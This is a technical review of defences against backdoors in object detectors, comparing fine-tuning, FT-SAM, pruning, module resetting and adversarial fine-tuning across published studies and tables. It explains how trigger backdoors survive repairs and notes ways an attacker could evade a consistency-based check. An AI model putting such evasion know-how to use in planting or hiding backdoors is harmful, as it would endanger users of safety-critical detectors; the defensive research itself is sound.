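In real detectors, clean images probably activate most backdoors slightly. Wang and colleagues found that backdoor training can change a detector's predictions on clean images. They collected the candidate boxes that Faster R-CNN produced on 800 clean COCO images, before non-maximum suppression (NMS). A clean detector's candidates followed the class frequencies of the training data, while a backdoored detector's candidates deviated clearly for several classes.

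Fine-tuning could correct such errors. However, this example used a scene-level attack that fills the image with false objects, and correcting the mix of classes on clean images might not weaken the detector's response to the trigger.

### Sharpness-aware fine-tuning

Zhu and colleagues proposed FT-SAM for classifiers in 2023 because plain fine-tuning barely changes the neurons involved in a backdoor. It replaces the ordinary training objective with

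min over w of max over ε of L(w + ε), with the size of ε at most ρ.

Here w stands for the weights, L for the loss on clean images and ε for a small change to the weights. The detector has to perform well even after the most harmful small change, which favours weights in a flat region of the loss over weights in a narrow dip. Each update takes four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current weights.
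2. Move the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
3. Compute the gradient again at this worse point.
4. Return to the original weights and update them with the second gradient.

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) and FT-SAM both search for harmful weight changes. ANP uses them to choose which channels to prune, while FT-SAM retrains the weights, aiming to shrink those of backdoor neurons.

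FT-SAM still depends on clean images. If a weight's input is zero on those images, the weight has no gradient, so step 2 doesn't change it. However, step 2's changes to earlier layers may push a silent channel's input above zero, and the second gradient can then reach that channel. FT-SAM should therefore help most when clean images come close to activating the trigger response. A detector's loss also sums over thousands of candidates, so the harmful change in step 2 may have little to do with any one object.

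### Tests from 2022 to 2025

*Untargeted Backdoor Attack Against Object Detection* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced the attack now known as UBA and tested pruning and fine-tuning against it. The trigger was a white patch in the middle of an object. On COCO, a backdoored Faster R-CNN scored 36.9 mAP on clean images and 10.6 on triggered ones. A clean detector still scored 35.2 on the triggered images, so the patches themselves did little harm.

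Fine-tuning the backdoored detector on 10% of the clean test images at the original learning rate left poisoned mAP below 15%, recovering less than a fifth of the difference from the clean detector. Pruning the neurons with the lowest activations instead of fine-tuning lowered poisoned mAP, and it fell further as more neurons were pruned.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the attack resists pruning. Pruning did not help, but damage to a detector lowers poisoned mAP whether or not a backdoor is present. The poisoned mAP before pruning is also hard to interpret, because stray boxes as well as hidden objects can lower it under UBA.

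*Detector Collapse* (Zhang et al., 2024) reports similar tests on YOLOv5 and COCO. Its attacks disturb the whole image, so mAP on triggered images (poisoned mAP) is a more suitable measure. A clean detector's poisoned mAP was 32.6%, but it was 2.1% under the SPONGE attack and 8.5% under BLINDING. After fine-tuning on 10% of the clean test images, again at the original learning rate, the attacked detectors' poisoned mAP remained below 13%. Pruning the least active neurons did not restore it at any pruning rate tested.

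*AnywhereDoor* (Lu et al., 2025) tested three repairs on a Faster R-CNN trained on PASCAL VOC. The table gives the clean mAP and, for five attack goals, the ASR in percent.

| Measure | No repair | Fine-tuning | Pruning | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean mAP | 53.1 | 53.6 | 18.3 | 18.6 |
| ASR: remove all objects | 97.5 | 95.5 | 61.1 | 61.1 |
| ASR: remove one class | 86.2 | 76.5 | 61.8 | 62.2 |
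| ASR: mislabel all objects | 97.8 | 89.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| ASR: turn one class into another | 80.6 | 69.6 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| ASR: add objects | 88.8 | 82.8 | 13.1 | 13.1 |

Fine-tuning preserved clean accuracy and lowered each attack success rate by 2 to 11 points. Pruning reduced the detector's clean mAP by about two thirds, but the trigger still removed 61.1% of objects.

That 61.1% is stronger evidence than the usual disappearance ASR. Lu and colleagues compare a detector's output on the same image with and without the trigger, and count a removal only if the detector produced a box without the trigger. Objects that the pruned detector misses anyway should therefore not enter the calculation, and the trigger removed most of the objects it could still detect. The comparison lacks a control with a different faint pattern. After heavy pruning, many boxes may score only just above the confidence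 threshold of 0.3, and any faint pattern laid over the image might push them below it.

The results for the other attack goals depend on how success is defined. Turning one class into another requires a new box with the attacker's chosen label, and adding objects requires extra boxes. A badly damaged detector does poorly at both even if the backdoor is intact, so the figures of 9% and 13% don't show that pruning removed it. In the "mislabel all objects" row, by contrast, an object counts as mislabelled if no box with its original class remains. Objects that vanish also meet this definition, and they may account for much of the 90%.

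Lu and colleagues do not report which layers they pruned or how many neurons they removed, so it is unclear whether lighter pruning would have worked better for the defender.

### Fine-tuning against BadDet+

*BadDet+* (Dunnett et al., January 2026) gave the defender far fewer images. It fine-tuned four traffic-sign detectors (FCOS, Faster R-CNN, DINO and YOLOv5) on 50 or 100 clean images, about 2% and 4% of the training data, using both plain fine-tuning and FT-SAM. It repeated each setting ten times with different random selections of images.

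Before any repair, the BadDet+ disappearance attack hid 84 to 92% of signs with randomly placed triggers, depending on the detector. Fine-tuning often weakened the backdoor, but the attack success rate stayed above 40% in most cases, even with 100 images. A driver-assistance system that misses two in five signs with triggers would still be dangerous.

When the goal was misclassification, the older BadDet attack generally survived fine-tuning better than BadDet+, although the reverse was true on FCOS. Dunnett and colleagues judged that the attacks remained a significant threat in every combination except BadDet on FCOS after FT-SAM.

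The learning rate may have limited these repairs. On classifiers, Wu and Wang removed most of the backdoor by fine-tuning at a high learning rate, but accuracy fell considerably. The detector tests of 2022 and 2024 kept the original learning rate, and *BadDet+* fine-tuned with the settings from its traffic-sign training, where the learning rate was already a tenth of the usual one. A higher rate might damage a detector fine-tuned on 100 images, but these studies did not test that trade-off.

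### The May 2026 benchmark

Of the five studies, only the May 2026 benchmark by Dunnett and colleagues reports ASR, TDR and the clean mAP ratio (RmAP) for both pruning and fine-tuning. The table gives the medians with the full clean sets, and the TDR covers misclassification only.

| Repair | VOC: ASR (%) | VOC: TDR (%) | VOC: RmAP | Signs: ASR (%) | Signs: TDR (%) | Signs: RmAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
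| Fine-tuning | 94.5 | 9.8 | 0.981 | 72.2 | 35.9 | 1.053 |
| Pruning | 96.7 | 3.1 | 0.721 | 87.0 | 13.2 | 1.018 |
| Pruning and fine-tuning | 94.7 | 9.2 | 0.972 | 74.7 | 34.8 | 1.066 |
| FT-SAM | 94.8 | 15.6 | 0.995 | 65.3 | 42.7 | 0.931 |

On Pascal VOC, none of the four repairs brought the median ASR below 94%. Pruning alone also reduced clean mAP by 28%. Fine-tuning after pruning restored almost all of that accuracy, but the result was no better than fine-tuning without pruning. In *AnywhereDoor*, fine-tuning after pruning recovered only 0.3 points of mAP, which suggests that Lu and colleagues fine-tuned too briefly or too gently for their Fine-Pruning result to be very informative.

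The repairs did somewhat better on traffic signs. *BadDet+* covers the same detectors, attacks and random trigger positions, so its undefended results give a rough baseline. Across the nine combinations, the median ASR without defence was 87%, and the median TDR for misclassification was 14%. Pruning barely changed either figure. Fine-tuning lowered the ASR by about 15 points and FT-SAM by about 22. FT-SAM also restored the most true detections, but it lowered clean mAP by 7%, whereas plain fine-tuning raised it by 5%.

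The traffic-sign result for pruning fits poorly with the dormant-neuron assumption. The pruned detectors had a median RmAP of 1.018, so they had lost no accuracy on clean images, and the channels the defender removed were unnecessary for the normal task. The backdoor evidently did not depend on those channels either.

Dunnett and colleagues also varied the pruning threshold from 10% to 90% to look for a better setting. For misclassification attacks, the ASR fell below 50% only at high thresholds, where clean accuracy had already collapsed.

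| Detector | Threshold above which ASR fell below 50% | Clean mAP | TDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 50% | severe loss | no improvement |
| DINO | 60% | severe loss | no improvement |
| FCOS | 70% | severe loss | no improvement |

The thresholds resemble those in the original Fine-Pruning experiments, where the ASR dropped after Liu and colleagues pruned 68 to 82% of the last convolutional layer. Unlike the detectors, their networks remained usable after losing that many channels. Since the TDR did not improve, the lower ASR on detectors shows only that a failing detector outputs fewer false labels.

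For disappearance attacks, the ASR rose steadily with the pruning threshold. Part of this rise occurs because objects that the detector misses as a result of pruning also count as successful attacks. If a backdoor hides 80 of 100 triggered signs and pruning makes the detector miss half of the other 20, the ASR rises from 80% to 90% although the backdoor is no stronger. The sweep rules out pruning as a practical repair, but it can't be used to measure how much of the backdoor survives. The comparison with and without the trigger in *AnywhereDoor* is better suited to measuring this.

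### Do the backdoor and the normal task share neurons?

In *Detector Collapse*, Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of pruning to an overlap between backdoor neurons and clean ones. If the same channels detect pedestrians and respond to the trigger, pruning the channels least active on clean images leaves them in place, and the backdoor fails only once pruning has also destroyed normal detection. This fits the loss of clean accuracy in the 2026 sweep. But Zhang and colleagues inferred the overlap from the failed pruning and did not measure it, so the failure is not independent evidence for their explanation.

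The best support comes from work on classifiers. Liu and colleagues developed a pruning-aware attack, and Li, Jiang and Yi found hybrid filters in ordinary poisoned networks.

Sharing is also plausible in detectors, given how attackers train them. Lu and colleagues started from detectors already trained on COCO. For *BadDet+*, Dunnett and colleagues trained a working detector further on poisoned data, using a tenth of the usual learning rate on COCO. Small changes to a trained network may be more likely to reuse its existing features than to build a separate trigger detector in spare channels. However, the theoretical argument in *BadDet+* assumes that trigger features are absent from clean images and uncorrelated with clean features, which is nearly the opposite. Both can be true if the trigger feature is an unusual combination of ordinary channels, as in the two-channel example, but this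 is also untested.

Other causes could produce the same results. The researchers may have pruned the wrong layers, or the ranking may have discarded channels for small objects first. The fixed confidence threshold may also make a detector fail before pruning reaches the backdoor. Removing channels one at a time from a backdoored detector, and checking the same objects with and without the trigger, would help separate these causes. None of the five studies does this, although researchers who plant their own backdoors have everything they need to do it.

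*Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking* (2022) found a similar pattern when it tested pruning on a tracker, a network that follows one chosen object through a video. Pruning the channels with the lowest activations on clean images substantially reduced precision on clean video, and precision on triggered video stayed below 30% at every pruning rate. This makes it less likely that the problem is limited to a few detectors, but it doesn't identify the cause.

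### Mask-based pruning remains untested

The pruning tests on detectors used Fine-Pruning or similar methods that rank neurons by activation. Luo and colleagues cite ANP as well as Fine-Pruning, but the procedure they describe removes the neurons with the lowest activations. There appears to be no published test of ANP, Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP) or any other mask-based method on a detector. The results above are therefore evidence against activation-based pruning, but provide little evidence about its successors, which did much better on classifiers.

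Adapting these methods to detectors would take more than substituting the detection loss. In a backdoored classifier, the harmful weight changes that ANP finds tend to push images towards the attacker's class. In a detector, the search might raise the loss more easily by turning thousands of background candidates into false boxes, and the mask would then single out the channels responsible for background.

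RNP looks for the class that a network predicts most often after unlearning its clean images. A detector might report no objects after unlearning, and a disappearance attack has no such class to find.

ANP's settings would also need new tuning. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applied ANP to the adapter, a small module in models that caption images and answer questions about them. It limited weight changes to 0.012 and pruned at a mask value of 0.5, compared with the 0.4 and 0.2 that Wu and Wang used on classifiers. A defender with a suspect detector has no triggered images to test such settings on.

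## Resetting the part of the detector that carries the backdoor

Zhang, Liang and Li reset a whole module of the detector and retrain it, whereas pruning tries to remove the backdoor one channel at a time. Their method appears to be the first removal method designed for detectors, and Dunnett and colleagues knew of no other when they published their own in May 2026.

The method is for two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN and compares their two modules, the region proposal network and the classification head. Zhang, Liang and Li reason that poisoned training creates a shortcut from the trigger to the attacker's output, and that this shortcut is usually mainly in one module. The two modules' outputs should then conflict for an object that carries the trigger.

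### Measuring the disagreement

Suppose a backdoor in the classification head hides pedestrians who wear a sticker. The proposal network still gives the pedestrian a high score, but the head rejects the region as background. The detection algorithm turns such disagreements into one number for the whole detector:

1. Run images with the trigger through the detector. For each proposal i, record the proposal network's score r(i) and the head's score p(i).
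2. Compute the difference s(i) = |r(i) − p(i)|.
3. Discard every difference that does not exceed a threshold ε, because small disagreements occur in any detector.
4. Average the remaining differences to get μ.
5. Report a backdoor if μ exceeds a second threshold θ, which Zhang, Liang and Li set to 0.58.

The proposal network scores only whether a region contains any object, while the head scores every class. The description of the algorithm does not specify how to compare their scores. The simplest reading, used in the invented example below, is that p(i) is the head's probability that the region is not background.

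| Proposal | Proposal network | Head, no sticker | Difference | Head, sticker | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, first box | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Pedestrian, second box | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Car | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Stop sign | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Shadow on the road | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

With ε at 0.3, three differences remain when the pedestrian wears the sticker. Their mean, μ, is 0.68, so the algorithm reports a backdoor. Without the sticker, only the shadow's difference remains, and μ is 0.40. If the filter kept all five differences, μ with the sticker would be only 0.42.

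The shadow is an example of normal disagreement. The head is meant to reject bad proposals, so even a clean detector has a μ well above zero. Zhang, Liang and Li trained clean and backdoored versions of four detectors, each with five random initialisations. Across the four detectors, the average μ ranged from 0.46 to 0.55 for the clean versions and from 0.61 to 0.72 for the backdoored ones.

The threshold of 0.58 separates the two groups, but it lies exactly halfway between the highest clean average and the lowest backdoored one. It may have been chosen after the scores were known, in which case the experiment doesn't show how well the threshold would work on a new detector. The margin is also only 0.03 on either side, so individual training runs could have crossed the threshold without changing the averages much.

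### Resetting and retraining

To remove the backdoor, the defender identifies the affected module, replaces its weights with random values, and fine-tunes the whole detector on clean images. Zhang, Liang and Li vary these images by distorting their colours and brightness and flipping some of them.

The earlier toy detector shows why a reset can succeed where fine-tuning fails. Its "person" score was z = 2p − 5t − 2, where p is the evidence of a pedestrian and t is the trigger, and fine-tuning on clean images left the −5 unchanged. A reset replaces all the weights, and the new weight on t might be 0.01. Fine-tuning then restores the 2p − 2 and doesn't change the 0.01. A pedestrian with p = 2 and the sticker now gets z = 2.01 and a confidence of 0.88, the same confidence as without the sticker.

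Resetting weights removes the backdoor only if the backdoor is in those weights. If the trigger acts in the layers that the two modules share and reduces p from 2 to 0, the new head still computes a score of about −2, which gives a confidence of 0.12.

Choosing which module to reset is also not straightforward. Zhang, Liang and Li reset the one with the highest average inconsistency, but a single number for the difference between two modules doesn't show which of them is wrong. Labels could settle this, because someone who knows that the region contains a pedestrian can tell that the head is at fault. Zhang, Liang and Li don't report which module was at fault in each detector.

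Zhang, Liang and Li cite the backdoor's disappearance after the reset and fine-tuning as evidence that they had found the right module. Resetting the other module for comparison would have been a better test. If that had worked equally well, the success would have come from retraining a large part of the detector, and locating the backdoor would have been unnecessary.

### Results on four detectors

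Zhang, Liang and Li tested the repair on COCO with four two-stage detectors: the basic Faster R-CNN; a version of it with a feature pyramid (FPN); Mask R-CNN, which also outlines each object's shape; and Double-Head R-CNN, which uses separate branches for classes and boxes. The trigger was a white patch in the centre of the object, a tenth of its width and height, and the poisoning rate was 5%. Luo and colleagues used the same settings for UBA, the attack that makes objects of any class disappear.

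The table gives mean average precision (mAP) in percent. The triggered test set had a patch on every object.

| Detector | Triggered: no repair | Triggered: fine-tuning | Triggered: reset | Clean: no repair | Clean: fine-tuning | Clean: reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 8.8 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 33.7 | 28.1 | 28.5 |
| Faster R-CNN with FPN | 9.5 | 14.9 | 29.1 | 36.7 | 30.8 | 29.1 |
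| Mask R-CNN | 9.8 | 16.4 | 30.1 | 37.3 | 31.3 | 30.1 |
| Double-Head R-CNN | 10.5 | 17.1 | 31.8 | 38.4 | 32.3 | 31.8 |

On triggered images, the reset detectors scored almost twice as high as the fine-tuned ones. Most of this gain seems to come from the reset, not the varied images. On the detector with the feature pyramid, resetting and fine-tuning without variation gave an mAP of 26.2. Colour distortion raised it to 27.3, and flipping raised it to 29.1.

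Zhang, Liang and Li summarise the results as a 90% improvement in the backdoor removal rate over fine-tuning. This figure matches the relative gain in poisoned mAP, not the proportion of backdoors removed or the reduction in a backdoor's effect. For Faster R-CNN, the poisoned mAP of 28.5 is 91% higher than the 14.9 from fine-tuning, and the gains for the other three detectors are between 84% and 95%.

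They also state that the loss of clean accuracy is below 4%. The loss is larger when measured against the backdoored detector before repair, which is the comparison a defender would care about. It is then 5.2 points for Faster R-CNN and up to 7.6 points for the others, which gives a clean mAP ratio (RmAP) between 0.79 and 0.85. The claim holds only if the loss is counted in points and measured against the fine-tuned detector. The loss is then at most 1.7 points, and Faster R-CNN gains 0.4.

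Plain fine-tuning alone lowered mAP by about 6 points, an RmAP of 0.83 to 0.84. In the later benchmark by Dunnett and colleagues, fine-tuning on 500 Pascal VOC images had a median RmAP of 0.98. The datasets and detectors differ, but a drop this large suggests that the clean set was too small for COCO's 80 classes or that the training was too aggressive. The reset may add little further damage. Gentler training might not reduce the drop, however, because a head with random weights has to learn every class again. The experimental settings don't give the number of clean images or training rounds, so a defender can't judge how much data the repair would take.

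### Identical scores on clean and triggered images

Each of the four repaired detectors has the same score on triggered images as on clean images, to three decimal places. The same is true of the five more detailed scores that Zhang, Liang and Li report, two at stricter or looser overlap thresholds and three for small, medium and large objects.

Completely removing the backdoor would not produce this result, because the patch still covers part of each object. Luo and colleagues measured the patch's effect on unpoisoned detectors. The same white patch lowered Faster R-CNN's score from 37.4 to 35.2, Sparse R-CNN's from 40.0 to 35.7, and that of TOOD, a one-stage detector, from 41.7 to 39.2. Three other patch designs lowered Faster R-CNN's score by 2.5 to 2.7 points. A perfectly repaired detector should show a similar drop.

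Zhang, Liang and Li take the agreement as confirmation that the backdoor was confined to the module they reset, but it is more likely the result of a mistake. They may have evaluated the repaired detectors twice on the same images, or copied one set of scores into both halves of the table. The paper contains at least one other slip of this kind. For the detector with the feature pyramid, the main results give an average precision of 31.7 at an IoU threshold of 0.75. The comparison of image variations gives 29.7 for the same configuration, though the other five scores match.

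If the shared scores come from clean images, the table doesn't show how the repaired detectors handle triggers. Faster R-CNN would then probably score around 26 on triggered images even with the backdoor completely removed, going by the drop that Luo and colleagues measured. If the scores come from triggered images, the repair worked about as well as stated and the loss of clean accuracy is smaller than it appears. Zhang, Liang and Li also show a photograph in which the backdoored detector misses a child with the trigger and the repaired one finds the child, so the repair had some effect, though its size remains uncertain.

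Without this problem, poisoned mAP would still be a weak measure here, because stray boxes can lower it even when few objects disappear. Dunnett and colleagues found this when they retested UBA, which hid no traffic signs on Faster R-CNN with randomly placed triggers. Zhang, Liang and Li report neither an attack success rate (ASR) nor how many triggered objects the detectors found. If the detectors in their experiment behaved similarly, retraining the head could have raised the mAP largely by removing stray boxes.

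### Which images the defender needs

The full procedure needs both triggered and clean images, as Dunnett and colleagues state in their fine-tuning paper. The detection algorithm takes a set of triggered images as input, and the removal algorithm uses the resulting inconsistency scores to decide which module to reset. The fine-tuning step uses only clean images, which explains why later papers disagree about whether the method needs triggered ones as well.

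This requirement removes much of the method's practical value. A defender who can put the trigger on a pedestrian doesn't need an inconsistency score to discover the backdoor, because the pedestrian vanishes from the output. The defender could also fine-tune the detector on triggered images with correct labels, which would train it directly to ignore the trigger. Zhang, Liang and Li don't compare their method with this simpler repair.

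The procedure makes more sense for a defender who has a few images from an incident but can't tell what caused the error. Someone with no triggered images could skip detection and reset the classification head as a precaution. That would need only clean images, but it would reduce accuracy even if the detector had no backdoor, and it would fail if the backdoor were outside that head.

### One-stage detectors and attacks on both modules

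One-stage detectors such as FCOS and YOLO have no separate proposal network whose output for each region could be compared with the final classification. The original YOLO computes both an object confidence and class scores, but they come from the same final layer, and a backdoor there could easily change them together. A defender could still reset the last layers of such a detector and fine-tune it, but would have to guess which ones. DETR-type detectors would need a different comparison too.

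Even on Faster R-CNN, the two modules may not disagree. Under the BLINDING attack from *Detector Collapse*, the proposal network and the head might both give a pedestrian a score of 0.05, so the difference is zero. The SPONGE attack raises scores in both modules, which has the same effect on the difference. When Wang and colleagues used the comparison as a scanner, it caught none of the SPONGE detectors.

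Repair is also harder in these cases. A new classification head can't recover a pedestrian whom the proposal network never proposes. The defender would have to reset both modules, keeping only the original detector's shared layers, and would probably need much more clean data. An attacker who controls training and knows about the defence could also add a penalty for disagreement between the modules.

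If the head misclassifies a car as a person with high confidence, both modules still agree that the region contains an object, so comparing their object scores would show nothing unusual. A version that accounts for individual classes might do better, but Zhang, Liang and Li tested only disappearance.

BadDet+ would be a useful next test because it hides nearly all triggered COCO objects from Faster R-CNN. Dunnett and colleagues describe the attack's penalty for this detector as lowering the true class's score relative to all competing classes. The penalty acts on the classification head and does not act directly on the proposal network, so the two modules' outputs may well disagree, and resetting the head might remove the backdoor.

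## Adversarial fine-tuning designed for detectors

Ordinary fine-tuning leaves most of a backdoor intact because clean images barely activate it, and the defender has no triggered images to add. Adversarial fine-tuning creates substitutes for those images. The defender searches for small pixel changes that make the network fail on a clean image, then trains the network to give the correct answer despite those changes. In May 2026, Dunnett and colleagues published a version for object detectors that builds on earlier work on classifiers. In their benchmark, it did far better than pruning and ordinary fine-tuning.

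### Worst-case changes as a stand-in for the trigger

For a classifier f with weights θ, an image x and its correct label y, the defender solves

min over θ of [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], with the size of δ at most ε.

Here δ is the perturbation to the image's pixels, and L is the classification loss. The inner step searches for the most harmful perturbation within the size limit ε, and the outer step changes the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. Adversarial Neuron Pruning and FT-SAM solve a similar problem, but they perturb the network's weights instead of the image.

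The earlier toy detector, with the score z = 2p − 5t − 2 for pedestrian evidence p and trigger t, shows why adversarial fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor. Suppose faint pixel changes can shift p and t by up to 0.4 each. For a pedestrian with p = 2, the most harmful combination is p = 1.6 and t = 0.4, which lowers z from 2 to −0.8 and the confidence from 0.88 to 0.31. Most of the drop comes from t, because the score is more sensitive to it. Since t is no longer 0, a training step at a learning rate of 0.1 now changes the weight on t from −5 to −4.97, and further steps can continue to weaken it.

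Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, found evidence of this effect in real classifiers. They perturbed images to cause misclassification without targeting a particular class. The errors were spread evenly over the wrong classes in clean classifiers, but backdoored ones assigned more than 40% of the perturbed images to the attacker's target class. The backdoored models' internal features for these images also resembled those for triggered images. For the WaNet attack, the average distance between the two sets of features was 16, compared with 48 when the perturbations came from a clean model.

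The match is only partial. In their survey of classifier defences, Dunnett and colleagues point out that at most 61% of the perturbations in these tests moved inputs into the target class. The others exploit weaknesses that any network has, and training against those can reduce clean accuracy without weakening the backdoor. Later methods try to make the search more selective.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, search for one perturbation to apply to all images, because a typical trigger also works on any image. The search raises the loss for the correct label, since the defender doesn't know which wrong label the attacker chose. Alternating between search and training gave erratic results over 20 runs, so their method, I-BAU, adjusts each weight update to account for how the worst perturbation would change with the weights.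 With 100 clean CIFAR-10 images, I-BAU cut the attack success rate (ASR) of one attack from 100% to 4%, while accuracy fell from 85% to 77%.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (SAU), search for a separate perturbation for each image but keep the original backdoored model as a reference. SAU looks for perturbations that make both the original and the partly repaired model predict the same wrong class, as a trigger that still works would. If the original backdoor works on every image, the repaired model's ASR can't exceed the share of images for which such a perturbation exists.

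That guarantee holds only if the trigger is within the size limit. Wei and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.2 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. SAU worked against WaNet on CIFAR-10, where the trigger's largest pixel changes averaged 0.17, but failed on Tiny-ImageNet, where they averaged 0.35.

SAU also did not always restore the correct label. After the repair, the Blend attack on Tiny-ImageNet succeeded 0.06% of the time, but the classifier labelled only 25% of the triggered images correctly, compared with 50% of the clean ones.

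When Dunnett and colleagues compared the three methods under common conditions for their survey, only SAU improved on plain fine-tuning overall. The method of Mu and colleagues had a similar ASR but reduced accuracy more, and I-BAU did worse on every measure. Worst-case perturbations therefore don't guarantee a better repair, and the result depends on which perturbations are used.

### One object at a time

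A direct transfer to detectors would perturb the whole image and raise the whole detection loss. The search could then do well by shifting boxes or creating errors on the road surface, neither of which resembles a sticker making a pedestrian disappear. Dunnett and colleagues instead concentrate both the search and the repair on one object per image:

1. Choose a labelled object as the target.
2. Allow pixel changes only inside its box.
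3. Find the target's matched predictions.
4. Adjust the pixels over 30 small steps so that these predictions go wrong.
5. Update the detector so that they become correct again.

For step 1, the defender can choose an object at random or use filtered weighted selection. The filter keeps only objects that the detector finds correctly in the clean image, with no confident wrong box on top of them. The defender then draws one of these with probability proportional to the detector's confidence in it. If the pedestrian scores 0.9, the car scores 0.6 and the detector misses the stop sign, the defender picks the pedestrian 60% of the time, the car 40% of the time and the sign never.

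The reasoning is that almost any disturbance can hide a sign that the detector barely sees, so a perturbation that hides such a sign reveals little about the backdoor. Dunnett and colleagues show mathematically that weighting by confidence helps if confident objects also tend to give more informative perturbations. That condition is plausible, but they did not measure whether it holds.

In step 2, each colour value may change by at most 8 of its 255 levels. The blue square used as the trigger in the main experiments makes far larger changes, such as about 127 levels per colour value when it turns a mid-grey pixel pure blue. This puts the trigger outside the search range, so the guarantee of Wei and colleagues doesn't apply. The repair depends on faint changes across the whole object activating some of the same features as a small, strong patch.

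Results on FCOS and YOLOv5 were worse with a perturbation limit of 32 levels than with 8, while the limit had little effect on DINO. Dunnett and colleagues think that a large range allows so many harmful perturbations unrelated to the backdoor that the useful ones become rare. Very small limits also worked poorly.

### Two ways to search for a harmful perturbation

The simpler search is classification-loss maximisation. With J as the set of matched predictions and |J| as their number, it solves

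max over δ of (1/|J|) × the sum over j in J of L(classification, j).

It leaves out the localisation loss, because neither attack goal requires moving the bounding box. Compared with using the full detection loss, this improved the repair of misclassification backdoors but made little difference for disappearance backdoors. On FCOS and YOLOv5, the classification part already dominated the full loss.

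Maximising the classification loss usually lowers the true class's score and raises all the wrong ones, which matches neither attack goal exactly. Dunnett and colleagues therefore designed a second search, soft-branch minimisation, which aims directly at one wrong class above the confidence threshold or every class below it. For each matched prediction, it uses the threshold τ, the highest score of any wrong class, s(wrong), and the highest score of any class, s(max):

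- The misclassification branch is L(mis) = softplus(τ − s(wrong)).
- The disappearance branch is L(dis) = softplus(s(max) − τ).

The function softplus(u) = ln(1 + eᵘ) is a smooth version of "u if positive, otherwise zero". L(mis) falls as the score of the strongest wrong class rises towards and past the threshold, while L(dis) falls as the highest score drops.

The misclassification branch has an extra term, L(con), that favours a single wrong class over several weak ones. The term is the entropy of the wrong-class scores, −Σ q ln q, where q is each wrong class's share of the total wrong-class score. It is zero when one wrong class has the entire total.

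Because the defender doesn't know the attacker's goal, a gate weights the two branches according to how close each is to its aim:

g(mis) = e^(−L(mis)) / (e^(−L(mis)) + e^(−L(dis))), and g(dis) = 1 − g(mis).

The search minimises the average over J of

L(search) = g(mis) × (L(mis) + L(con)) + g(dis) × L(dis).

### The repair loss

Once the search has produced a perturbed image x′, the detector trains on both the clean and the perturbed image with the usual detection loss. The method adds two terms for the target's matched predictions, where s(true) is the score of the correct class:

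- The recovery term is L(rec) = softplus(τ − s(true)), which pushes the correct class above the threshold.
- The suppression term is L(sup) = softplus(s(wrong) − τ), which pushes the wrong classes below it.

The full loss is

L = L(detection, x) + L(detection, x′) + (λ/|J|) × the sum over j in J of [ L(rec) + L(sup) ].

The weight λ is 0.1 for FCOS and DINO and 0.01 for YOLOv5. Averaging over J keeps the other objects and the background from diluting the two added terms.

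The following table gives invented scores for one matched prediction on a pedestrian, with three classes and a threshold of 0.5. The last column shows scores the detector might give the same perturbed image after the repair.

| | Before the search | After the search | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "person" | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Score for "car" | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Score for "stop sign" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
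| L(mis) | 0.72 | 0.60 | – |
| L(dis) | 0.74 | 0.80 | – |
| L(con) | 0.33 | 0.24 | – |
| g(mis) and g(dis) | 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.55 and 0.45 | – |
| L(search) | 0.90 | 0.82 | – |
| L(rec) | – | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| L(sup) | – | 0.80 | 0.51 |

At the start, "car" is 0.05 below the threshold and "person" is 0.10 above it, so misclassification is closer and the gate favours it slightly. The search then raises "car" and lowers "person" until the detector reports a car. The recovery term responds to the low "person" score, and the suppression term responds to the high "car" score. Without suppression, the detector could raise "person" to 0.85 and leave "car" at 0.70, which would produce a double detection.

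The gate weights the two branches almost equally in this example, and its formula prevents it from ever strongly favouring one. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so with a threshold of 0.5 each branch gets between 38% and 62% of the weight. Even the most extreme threshold gives neither branch more than 73%. Dunnett and colleagues show that the gate approaches an either-or choice when the two losses are very far apart, but bounded scores prevent the losses from being that far apart. The search is better understood as a blend of both goals. The ablations don't compare the gate with a fixed equal mixture, so the gate's contribution is unknown.

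### Results for the strongest variant

Dunnett and colleagues recommend soft-branch minimisation with filtered selection and both repair terms. On Pascal VOC, this variant had a median ASR of 16.3% and a median true detection rate (TDR) of 67.6%. On the Mapillary traffic signs, its median ASR was 3.7% and its median TDR was 86.1%. The lowest median ASR among the pruning and fine-tuning baselines was 94.5% on VOC and 65.3% on the traffic signs.

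The repair reduced the detectors' clean accuracy by about a tenth, with a clean mAP ratio (RmAP) of 0.900 on VOC and 0.905 on signs.

The pooled medians don't show the large difference between attack goals, so the next table separates the goals for all the variants. ASR is in percent, and RmAP covers all attacks.

| Search, object choice | Repair terms | VOC: misclassification ASR | VOC: disappearance ASR | VOC: RmAP | Signs: misclassification ASR | Signs: disappearance ASR | Signs: RmAP |
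|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-branch, filtered | no | 64.9 | 36.4 | 0.969 | 23.9 | 13.8 | 0.980 |
| Soft-branch, filtered | yes | 12.6 | 37.9 | 0.900 | 1.4 | 25.1 | 0.905 |
| Soft-branch, random | no | 72.8 | 37.9 | 0.981 | 33.1 | 13.6 | 0.982 |
| Soft-branch, random | yes | 18.5 | 40.4 | 0.956 | 16.7 | 15.5 | 0.951 |
| Loss maximisation, filtered | no | 31.9 | 36.7 | 0.993 | 3.2 | 10.2 | 0.992 |
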